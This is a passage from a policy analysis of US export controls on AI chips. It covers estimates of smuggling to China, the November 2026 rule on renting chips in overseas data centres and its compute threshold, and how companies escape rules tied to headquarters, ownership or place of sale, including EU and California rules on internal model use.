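These amounts are a poor guide to how much smuggling takes place. A case begins only when investigators find something, so a rise in cases can result from more smuggling or better enforcement. The rules that determine what counts as smuggling also change. In January 2026, three months after Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling chips that included H200s, the US government began to consider applications to sell H200s to China.

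### Estimating how many chips reached China

In an early estimate, published in 2025, CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It had to rely largely on press reports of individual deals and on evidence from resellers. The top of the range was dozens of times the bottom, so the estimate showed that smuggling was more than trivial but not whether it mattered much to China's total supply.

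The newest estimate is much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they need, have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and a newer Blackwell chip uses about 2. If the estimate includes that shared equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would supply roughly 750,000 Blackwell chips or 1.1 million H100s. If it counts only the chips' own power, the number of chips would be higher. The estimate is not directly comparable with the CNAS figure, which covered a single year.

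The court cases cannot confirm a total that large. At about $50,000 per chip, server included, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips and $13.3 billion about 266,000. Nobody has shown that all the servers in the Super Micro case and all the hardware in Megaspeed's contracts went to China. Even if they did, together they would be less than half of the lower figure.

Nanos and colleagues rely partly on public trade records, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. As with Hong Kong in 1998, the size of the gap proves little on its own. The researchers point out that China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia, whether or not the trade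 was legal. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

Nanos and colleagues' better evidence is the average price. The servers that China imported through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the price jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so they conclude that many of these contained AI chips. This is reasonable, though recording whole racks of ordinary servers as single units could produce the same average. They value the suspicious trade in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it were $400,000 servers with eight Blackwell chips each, it would amount to about 220,000 chips, or 0.44 gigawatts.

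The remaining gigawatt or so would have to come from earlier years and from routes these statistics don't cover. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which would not appear as trade between Malaysia and China. The Gatekeeper case shows that such a route existed, but it doesn't show how many chips went through it.

SemiAnalysis also compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China. The difference may consist of diverted chips, but a small error in either of these large numbers can produce a large error in the difference. The table gives an imaginary example.

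| Quantity | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to buyers outside China | 6.0 million | ±0.12 million (2%) |
| Chips located in data centres outside China | 5.2 million | ±0.52 million (10%) |
| Chips in transit, in storage or already retired | 0.3 million | ±0.15 million (50%) |
| Residual | 0.5 million | ±0.55 million |

The residual is 6.0 − 5.2 − 0.3, or 0.5 million chips. If the three errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares:

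√(0.12² + 0.52² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.55

The true number could therefore be anywhere from zero to just over a million. Better sales data would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the analyst's count of located chips. Halving the error in that count to 5% would narrow the range to between about 180,000 and 820,000, which would rule out zero. Technical checks of each chip's location could reduce the error further.

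The errors may not be independent or random, either. If analysts consistently overlook small private data centres that together hold 300,000 chips, the residual will overstate diversion by 300,000. Some missing chips may be in Russia or Iran. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents count as located, so the residual excludes them even though they supply computing power to the same customers.

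SemiAnalysis has more detailed data than this example assumes, and its price evidence makes it hard to believe that the true figure is close to zero, so large-scale diversion is likely. But its total of 1.5 gigawatts depends heavily on private records of shipments and data centres. A regulator should treat that number as one well-informed firm's estimate until others can reproduce it.

### Whether the controls still bind

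Many chips can get past export controls and the controls can still leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so the evidence has to come from signs of scarcity.

A price premium is one such sign. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold for about 50% more in China than in the United States. If Chinese buyers could have ordered freely from abroad, competition would have reduced the difference to roughly the cost of shipping and import taxes. At a 50% premium, a company with a fixed budget gets a third fewer chips, usually without the manufacturer's support. However, this price is more than a year old and predates both the legal sales of H200s and the increase in suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found in 2026.

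Chinese developers have also described a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A laboratory might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker model, or to avoid questions about chips it should not have. Spending is harder to fake, and Tencent's $1.2 billion rental deal in Japan suggests that the company could not easily get enough chips at home.

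The most recent comparison concerns Chinese-made chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computation per unit of energy than Nvidia's.

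The comparison covers one site in each country, so it doesn't show that China has 7% of America's computing power. It leaves out smuggled chips in other Chinese data centres and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But it does show that domestic production has not yet made Nvidia's chips unnecessary, which is why people still pay extra for them. Smuggled chips are an imperfect substitute for a large site of this kind, because buyers who receive them in small, irregular batches will struggle to build one big cluster, and training across many smaller ones is less efficient.

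Beijing, not American controls, is now causing some of the shortage by keeping out H200s, which were reportedly held up in Hong Kong. A regulator who attributes the whole gap between Chinese and American computing power to the controls will therefore overestimate their effect. Beijing may have refused the chips to protect its own chipmakers, so its refusal does not show that Chinese developers have enough.

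The controls probably still limit China's access to AI chips. In the fairly similar case of the sanctions on Russia, buyers replaced about half of what they had lost and paid more for it, and Russian companies still produced less. China may have replaced a larger share, because a few thousand servers are easier to move than an industrial economy's supply of parts. The most useful new evidence would be a regular series of Chinese prices for restricted chips. If the premium fell close to zero while Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips abroad, the most likely reason would be that smuggling had grown enough to meet demand at home. If the premium and the foreign rentals fell together, domestic chips would probably be the reason.

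## Controlling chips that are rented and never shipped

Sending a restricted Nvidia chip to China without a licence is a crime, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. The data centre's owner could declare the chip truthfully at every border, so trade records would show nothing wrong.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

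US export law controls the movement of goods across borders and of software and technical information to people abroad. Someone who rents a chip over the internet receives none of these. They send data and get results back, while the chip stays in its rack. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces the official position to January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Few people trained AI models on rented machines then, so the opinion left little AI training uncontrolled.

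BIS could still have restricted rentals indirectly by attaching conditions to a chip's export licence, such as a ban on renting the chip to certain customers. Tan notes that BIS had not used this power to control foreign cloud services. Malaysia could also import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, so BIS could not attach conditions to them.

### How Chinese companies came to train in Southeast Asia

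The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 created customers for data centres just outside China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of this business. Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, and people in the industry think it could become the world's second-largest hub after Virginia, largely because of Chinese customers. ByteDance reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of one operator, DayOne. Tan adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

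The best-documented rentals are INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, Tencent's 15,000 in Japan and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

Nvidia set its own limits before the government did. According to Parekh, it asked cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a cap that has varied from 30% to 49%, and to push out Chinese managers and investors. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that partners had to give at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese customers. A quota like this limits the share of a data centre's compute that Chinese customers can rent but not the amount, so a site with 36,000 chips could still rent more than 17,000 to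 Chinese companies.

In 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS began to review the rentals, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Officials were making one list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was legal. The review followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A White House official had accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others through an unnamed party in Thailand.

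### Two attempts that never took effect

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required permission to export advanced chips to many more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would have presumed approval until a country used up its allocation of chips, and refused applications after that. Such an allocation limits rental without anyone having to identify the renters, because a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. It also restricts every other customer in the country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not issue a replacement for 18 months.

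In 2024 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to change the definition of an export, but the bill stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It would count remote access to a controlled chip as an export, whether the chip was in Malaysia or Virginia, and let BIS impose civil and criminal penalties on cloud companies that broke the resulting rules. The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote those rules.

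The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Nanos and colleagues listed it among forthcoming legislation on 4 December. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again in the House.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council developed the rule that BIS finally issued. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning it applies before the public comment period ends, in this case on 19 January 2027.

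The rule controls the chips that the data centre uses and does not make renting an export, so Wiley considers the 2009 opinion narrowed but not entirely overturned. Under a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, anyone who exports a restricted chip, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use it to supply significant computing power to certain companies. BIS decides on applications case by case.

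The threshold for "significant" is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' performance scores. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the customers as "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, and the difference could matter. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, they would exceed the threshold together but none would come close alone, so a cautious operator will add up their rentals.

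Operators must count data centres together if the sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. It also covers customers anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Indirect access counts, so a licence is still required when a Chinese customer uses a data centre through a reseller. Exporters and data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

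**Foreign-made servers.** US export rules often exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on this exemption here, so putting an American chip in a server assembled abroad doesn't free it from the rules.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose a Japanese data centre imports 5,000 Blackwell chips for local customers and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company a year later. The original export was lawful, but the change of use now requires a licence. The owner or operator has to apply for it, even if it had no part in the export.

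Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators that already had restricted chips that they could keep using them until further notice. The November rule gives operators that supply significant compute to Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. After that, these operators "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to those that want to buy next year's chips but less serious for those that already have all they need.

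The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Japan is not on the list, so a Japanese data centre needs a licence only if its customers bring it under § 744.24.

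**American companies.** Chips going to a company in the five countries are exempt from that country-based requirement if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Even with the exemption, § 744.24 still applies to an American company's data centre in Malaysia if it rents enough chips to ByteDance.

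BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. That gives Malaysia a reason to police its own data centres. But Washington will need to specify what it expects, or governments may do as little as the tax havens did after the G20 threatened them in 2009.

### What 12 million TPP permits

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them fall just under the threshold. A GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips with a TPP of about 40,000 each, or 2.88 million in total, so at most four racks fit under it. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have had 500 racks. INF Tech's much smaller rental was nearly eight times the threshold, and Tencent's was about 50 times.

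Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, whichever chips the data centre uses. At 40% of that speed, 90 days of work comes to:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table applies the same rate to training runs and legal thresholds that came up earlier.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Time just under the threshold |
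|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1 hour |
| Pre-training Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 19 days |
| Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Reaching California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |

These times would roughly halve with 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, because a chip with a given TPP does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A future chip that trained well with 4-bit numbers would halve them again. The same legal threshold therefore permits more calculation as developers learn to work with less precise numbers.

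Without a licence, one data centre can supply enough compute in a few months to train a model like V3, the base for R1, but not enough to train a frontier model of late 2026 in any useful time. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, but even a run of 5 × 10²⁵ would take more than five years at the 16-bit rate. Better algorithms will gradually allow the permitted compute to train more capable models. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, four months of unlicensed rental in late 2028 would be enough to match a model that takes about two years of rental to train today.

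The threshold is much less restrictive for work that starts from an existing model. A Chinese laboratory could pre-train a model at home, then rent chips abroad for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training, which would take less than a month at this rate. In practice it would take longer, because memory speed limits this kind of training.

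Tan had suggested that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. A developer would need about 14 times the threshold BIS chose to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four and a half months. BIS's lower threshold seems justified because so much progress now comes from post-training and customers can rent from more than one data centre.

### Knowledge, links and recommenders

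The rule adds up compute by site and network link, but not by customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000 chips, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

For inference, spreading chips across sites is nearly as good as having them all in one place, since each site can answer different users without exchanging data with the others. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's prediction that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models overseas, and the rule's structure would favour this. Training across ten sites is less efficient, but using sites of 700 chips would waste much less than using the tiny clusters in Rahman's estimates.

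It is debatable whether a shared training run would make the sites "linked". The customer's software would exchange updates among them, but the operators might share no agreement or network and might not know about each other. BIS could settle this by saying that a customer's own connections count as links. It would also need to give operators a way to learn of these connections, such as a declaration from each large customer of what it rents elsewhere.

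In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. An exporter that ships 5,000 chips to a newly formed company with no visible customers therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions. But the test applies to what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction. If the data centre signs a Chinese tenant a year later, responsibility falls on the operator, which may have no business in the United States apart from buying its chips.

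The recommender exemption depends on what a customer does with the chips, which is hard for an operator to see. Tan had warned that such a distinction would leave cloud providers to separate low-risk commercial work from high-risk training. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models, and the same chips can do either job. If it rented 5,000 Blackwell chips for recommendations and moved just over 6% of them to language models, those moved chips would exceed the threshold. Large recommenders also increasingly use the same type of neural network as language models, so even an inspector who saw the code might find it hard to tell the two uses apart. A safer exemption would cover only chips that are poorly suited to training large models, or would require the customer to keep logs for an auditor.

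### What cloud providers can learn about their customers

Export licensing already involves customer checks. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that, under the January 2026 policy on the H200, BIS grants case-by-case review only to exports with know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that buyers of the chips must vet their own customers, particularly to exclude any that are on US prohibited lists or have ties to foreign militaries. A provider can check a name against a list in seconds. The November rule also requires it to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, which no list records for every company.

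Providers can check several kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers | Who signed the contract and sometimes who owns them | Shell companies in places that keep ownership private |
| Payments | Which account the money came from | An intermediary can pay |
| Login addresses | Where users appear to be | Virtual private networks hide their location |
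| Chips reserved and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Rentals from other providers are missing |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one job | It does not show what the job is for |

A provider might have to trace several layers of ownership to find out who is using its chips, as Alibaba's case shows. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, summarised by The Next Web, Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia that belonged to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under US investigation. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a shell company in Singapore, which belonged to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. A provider that looked up only the company on the contract would have found a Singaporean customer.

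Alibaba had this arrangement when remote access was legal and it had less to lose from discovery. A company that now needs a licence has a stronger reason to hide, and may use an owner that is Chinese in practice but not registered as Chinese. Registers can't expose this, but a provider might notice that the supposed customer has no staff or products that would explain needing thousands of chips.

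The provider also earns money from the customer it is supposed to reject. Tan expects most of the vetting to fall on cloud companies anyway, because US government auditors have found that BIS is already stretched by checking hardware exports. Checks therefore work best on large, established customers with audited accounts and on providers that depend on future supplies of American chips, and worst on new resellers in countries with closed registers. A regulator could require more of such resellers, for instance by barring them from large rentals until they name the people who will use the chips.

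### Costs and benefits

The argument for the rule is that if 10,000 chips in Shanghai would help China's military, so would 10,000 chips in Malaysia, because a Chinese company can rent them and do nearly the same work. Tan adds that remote access weakens American bargaining power over chip licences, since Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips that its companies can rent elsewhere. It also helps Chinese developers compete with the American companies that pay to develop frontier models.

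Opponents think rented chips are better for the United States than the likely alternatives. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, argue that rental sends profits to American companies, leaves Chinese laboratories slightly less motivated to use domestic chips, and lets the US monitor what the laboratories do and cut off their access almost instantly. They favour some restrictions, but prefer limits like those in the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia blames export controls for the loss of its Chinese market and warned, before the rule came out, that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next".

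Cutting off a company's access stops its next training run, but the company can copy a finished model home in hours and keep it. To prevent that, the US government would have to act before it knew how capable the model would be. Monitoring is also limited. Tan notes that US surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, but many of the data centres in question belong to companies from other countries.

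The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge. Tan fears that rental controls will speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that data centres in Southeast Asia will turn to Chinese suppliers to avoid American paperwork. But Beijing was already refusing H200s that Washington had licensed, so it did not need this rule as a reason to favour domestic chips. Tan also acknowledges that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export now. Most Chinese companies that lose rented Nvidia chips will probably have less compute for the next year or two, and the switch to Chinese hardware is a longer-term risk.

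The commercial cost appeared within days. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis put the total cloud business delayed or cancelled at $12.58 billion. Some of this business may return once BIS starts to issue licences, and operators can rent some of the chips to other customers.

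The figure also combines the effects of two controls. The licence requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers targets the rentals. The licence requirement for five countries also delays chips for a Malaysian bank or a Brazilian university with no Chinese customers. If most of the $12.58 billion comes from the country requirement, BIS could recover much of it by quickly approving well-known local buyers, without giving Chinese companies more compute.

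China may retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides later suspended their measures for a year. China manufactures 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons makers depend on them.

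The rule also leaves Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States, or to build data centres there and use them from China. Tan predicted in May that closing only the foreign route would push them to do this. He suspects that they have so far preferred other countries because American agencies can monitor them more easily in the United States. It is also the least harmful place for the activity to move, because American officials could inspect the sites and a court could order an operator to hand over its records. But a Chinese company could still take home any model it trained there, so a government that wants to deny China training capacity will need the Remote Access Security Act or something like it.

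## Deciding which companies, places and uses a rule covers

The November 2026 chip rule applies to a data centre in Malaysia because of where its customers have their headquarters. The US government could instead have based the rule on where the chips are, who owns the customer, or where the finished model is sold. This choice determines who can escape a rule by moving, and how much moving costs. Companies that pick a country for its lenient rules, a practice called jurisdiction shopping, usually change whichever of these connections costs least to change.

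| What the rule depends on | Who can move most easily | Main cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Start-ups with few staff | Relocating or replacing staff, and possible objections from the country they leave |
| Ownership | Investors with a stake near the limit | Selling shares or giving up votes |
| Place of training | Companies that rent chips | Higher rents, or a new data centre for companies that own theirs |
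| Place of offer | Companies with few customers there | All revenue from that market |
| Release | Companies that gain most from using the model themselves | Revenue from customers until release |

### Headquarters and owners

The licence requirement for selling advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, which also covers their foreign subsidiaries, dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too. A year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. During that year, an exporter could have believed in good faith that a Chinese company's subsidiary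 in Singapore needed no licence.

The Entity List, a separate control, names companies to which exporters can't send certain American goods without a licence. It has historically covered only the companies it names, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) explains that BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to close this loophole and match the Treasury's sanctions, which already extend to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

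BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule that November, about six weeks after it took effect. Squire Patton Boggs says it did so in exchange for China pausing its new rare-earth controls. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. Until then the lists apply only to the entities and addresses on them, although Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, notes that BIS still pursues shell companies and fronts. The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because the headquarters test covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anyway.

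BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean about 245 fewer licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters. That estimate, small for a rule that provoked such a strong Chinese response, leaves out sales that exporters would have dropped without applying.

The Affiliates Rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners, direct and indirect, and also counts stakes held by unlisted companies that need a licence themselves, according to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a chip distributor. The listed company's economic share of the distributor is only 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, but the rule covers the distributor because each stake in the chain is at least 50%. If the listed company cut its stake in the holding company to 49%, the rule would cover neither the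 holding company nor the distributor, even though the listed company's share of the distributor would fall only from 30% to 24.5%.

Sanctioned Russians have made changes of this kind. The US Treasury sanctioned the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska and his company En+ in April 2018, then lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019 after he cut his stake from about 70% to just under 45% in an openly negotiated deal. The Treasury also limited his voting rights to 35%, so it evidently did not think a smaller stake was enough to end his control. Andrey Melnichenko used a simpler method. He gave up his interest in the trust behind the fertiliser maker EuroChem the day before the EU sanctioned him in March 2022, and his wife replaced him as its beneficiary. The EU sanctioned her three months later.

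These cases prove that some owners respond to the limit, but not how many. A regulator with exact figures for every stake could look for bunching just below 50%, but many registers are too coarse for this. Britain's, for example, records ownership in bands, so a stake of 49.9% looks the same as one of 30%.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as web research on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The product was only a few months old. A small software company can evidently move its headquarters within months, and the American headquarters test no longer applies to it if it has no Chinese parent after the move.

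Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. China opened an investigation almost at once and later blocked the purchase on national security grounds, although Manus was by then a Singaporean company. In early June 2026 Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. Citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", it told some users that it would delete any data they had generated since the purchase, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

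Moving to Singapore therefore changed the company's status under a headquarters test, but China could still stop the sale, presumably because the founders and investors had people and business within its reach. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June that early investors, including Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion for the company and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. If Manus also moved its headquarters back, American chip exporters would again need a licence to supply it.

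A government that relies only on a company's headquarters address will miss companies like this one. It could also consider where the staff work, where they developed the technology and where the company was based a few years earlier. Each of these is harder to change than an address, but they can point to different countries. Exporters would therefore need an official ruling in doubtful cases. These extra criteria would also burden founders who left China for good.

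### Where a developer trains and where it sells

Where a model is trained is a weak basis for deciding whether a rule covers it. A developer can rent chips in another country and copy the finished model home, as Chinese companies have done. Moving is expensive only for developers that own their data centres, since they would have to find a new site with enough electricity and leave the old one idle or rent it out. A rule based on location therefore mostly affects companies that have already built data centres in the country that adopts it.

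The EU instead bases its rules for general-purpose models mainly on where a developer offers the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the AI Act applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would have the same duties as long as it kept its European customers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of nationality. In practice, the state can enforce the law against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection to California, such as customers or staff there.

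To escape a rule based on sales, a developer has to give up the sales. Say a share s of its worldwide revenue comes from the EU, and a fraction m of that revenue is left after the cost of serving those customers. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is normally 3% of worldwide revenue. If p is the yearly chance of receiving that fine, and compliance costs are small enough to ignore, leaving pays only when:

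0.03 × p > m × s

If s is 20% and m is 50%, the right-hand side is 0.10, so the developer should stay even if it expects the maximum fine every year. If s is 2% and m is still 50%, the right-hand side is 0.01, and the developer should leave if the chance of that fine is above one in three.

Delaying a single feature is much cheaper. If the first developer has revenue of $20 billion, its European revenue is $4 billion. A feature that adds 5% to European revenue would bring in $100 million a year after costs, so holding it back for six months would cost $50 million. If lawyers saw a 10% chance that an immediate launch would lead to the maximum fine of $600 million, the expected fine would be $60 million, so the delay would be worthwhile.

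Companies have behaved much as this predicts. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple launched AI features in the United States in October 2024 and brought them to iPhones in the EU the following spring. Apple blamed the delay on the EU's competition law for large digital platforms.

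When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use the versions that could interpret images. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for the restriction. But the licence let people in the EU use products that others had built with those versions, so European consumers could still encounter the model, and any risks it carried, even though European developers could not build with it.

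None of these cases is good evidence about the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025. The companies complained mainly about privacy and competition law. Rules on data and platforms can also require changes to the product, which may cost much more than notifying a regulator about a training run.

Threats to leave have been a poor guide to what companies do. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI did block ChatGPT in Italy that spring after an order from the country's privacy regulator, but restored it within a month with new privacy notices and age checks. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and kept selling in Europe. A company that refuses to sign gives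 up far less than one that leaves, and still puts pressure on the regulator.

### Use without release

A developer can benefit from a model without selling it, above all by using it to write code and do research for the next model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A law that requires approval before release, as Senator Schiff's bill would, could lengthen this period. If approval took four months, the company's engineers could use the model while the public waited, unless the law also covered internal use.

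Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Other duties apply even if it never releases the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a large developer's published safety plan must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and Latham & Watkins adds that it must also cover the security of unreleased parameters. The developer must also send the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

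The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market, and its definition of these models excludes any used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. But the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties of providers of advanced models run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Together, these positions make a training run's legal status depend on whether the company later puts the model on the EU market. A company that plans to sell the model in Europe has to assess its risks during training, while one that never releases an identical model may have no duties under the Act.

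Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act already covers much internal use. His argument depends on the difference between a model and a system, where a system is a model combined with the tools and permissions it needs to work. The Act covers providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. So if a laboratory gave its engineers in Dublin a coding agent based on an unreleased model, that model would be covered.

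There is a serious objection in the same recital, which excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, provided that nobody's rights are affected. A regulator could reply that an agent that helps build the next commercial model is essential to a product, but no court has decided this. The laboratory could also let its engineers in California use the agent but not its staff in Dublin. Pistillo points to another clause, which covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but a company could avoid that too by keeping the research results out of its European offices.

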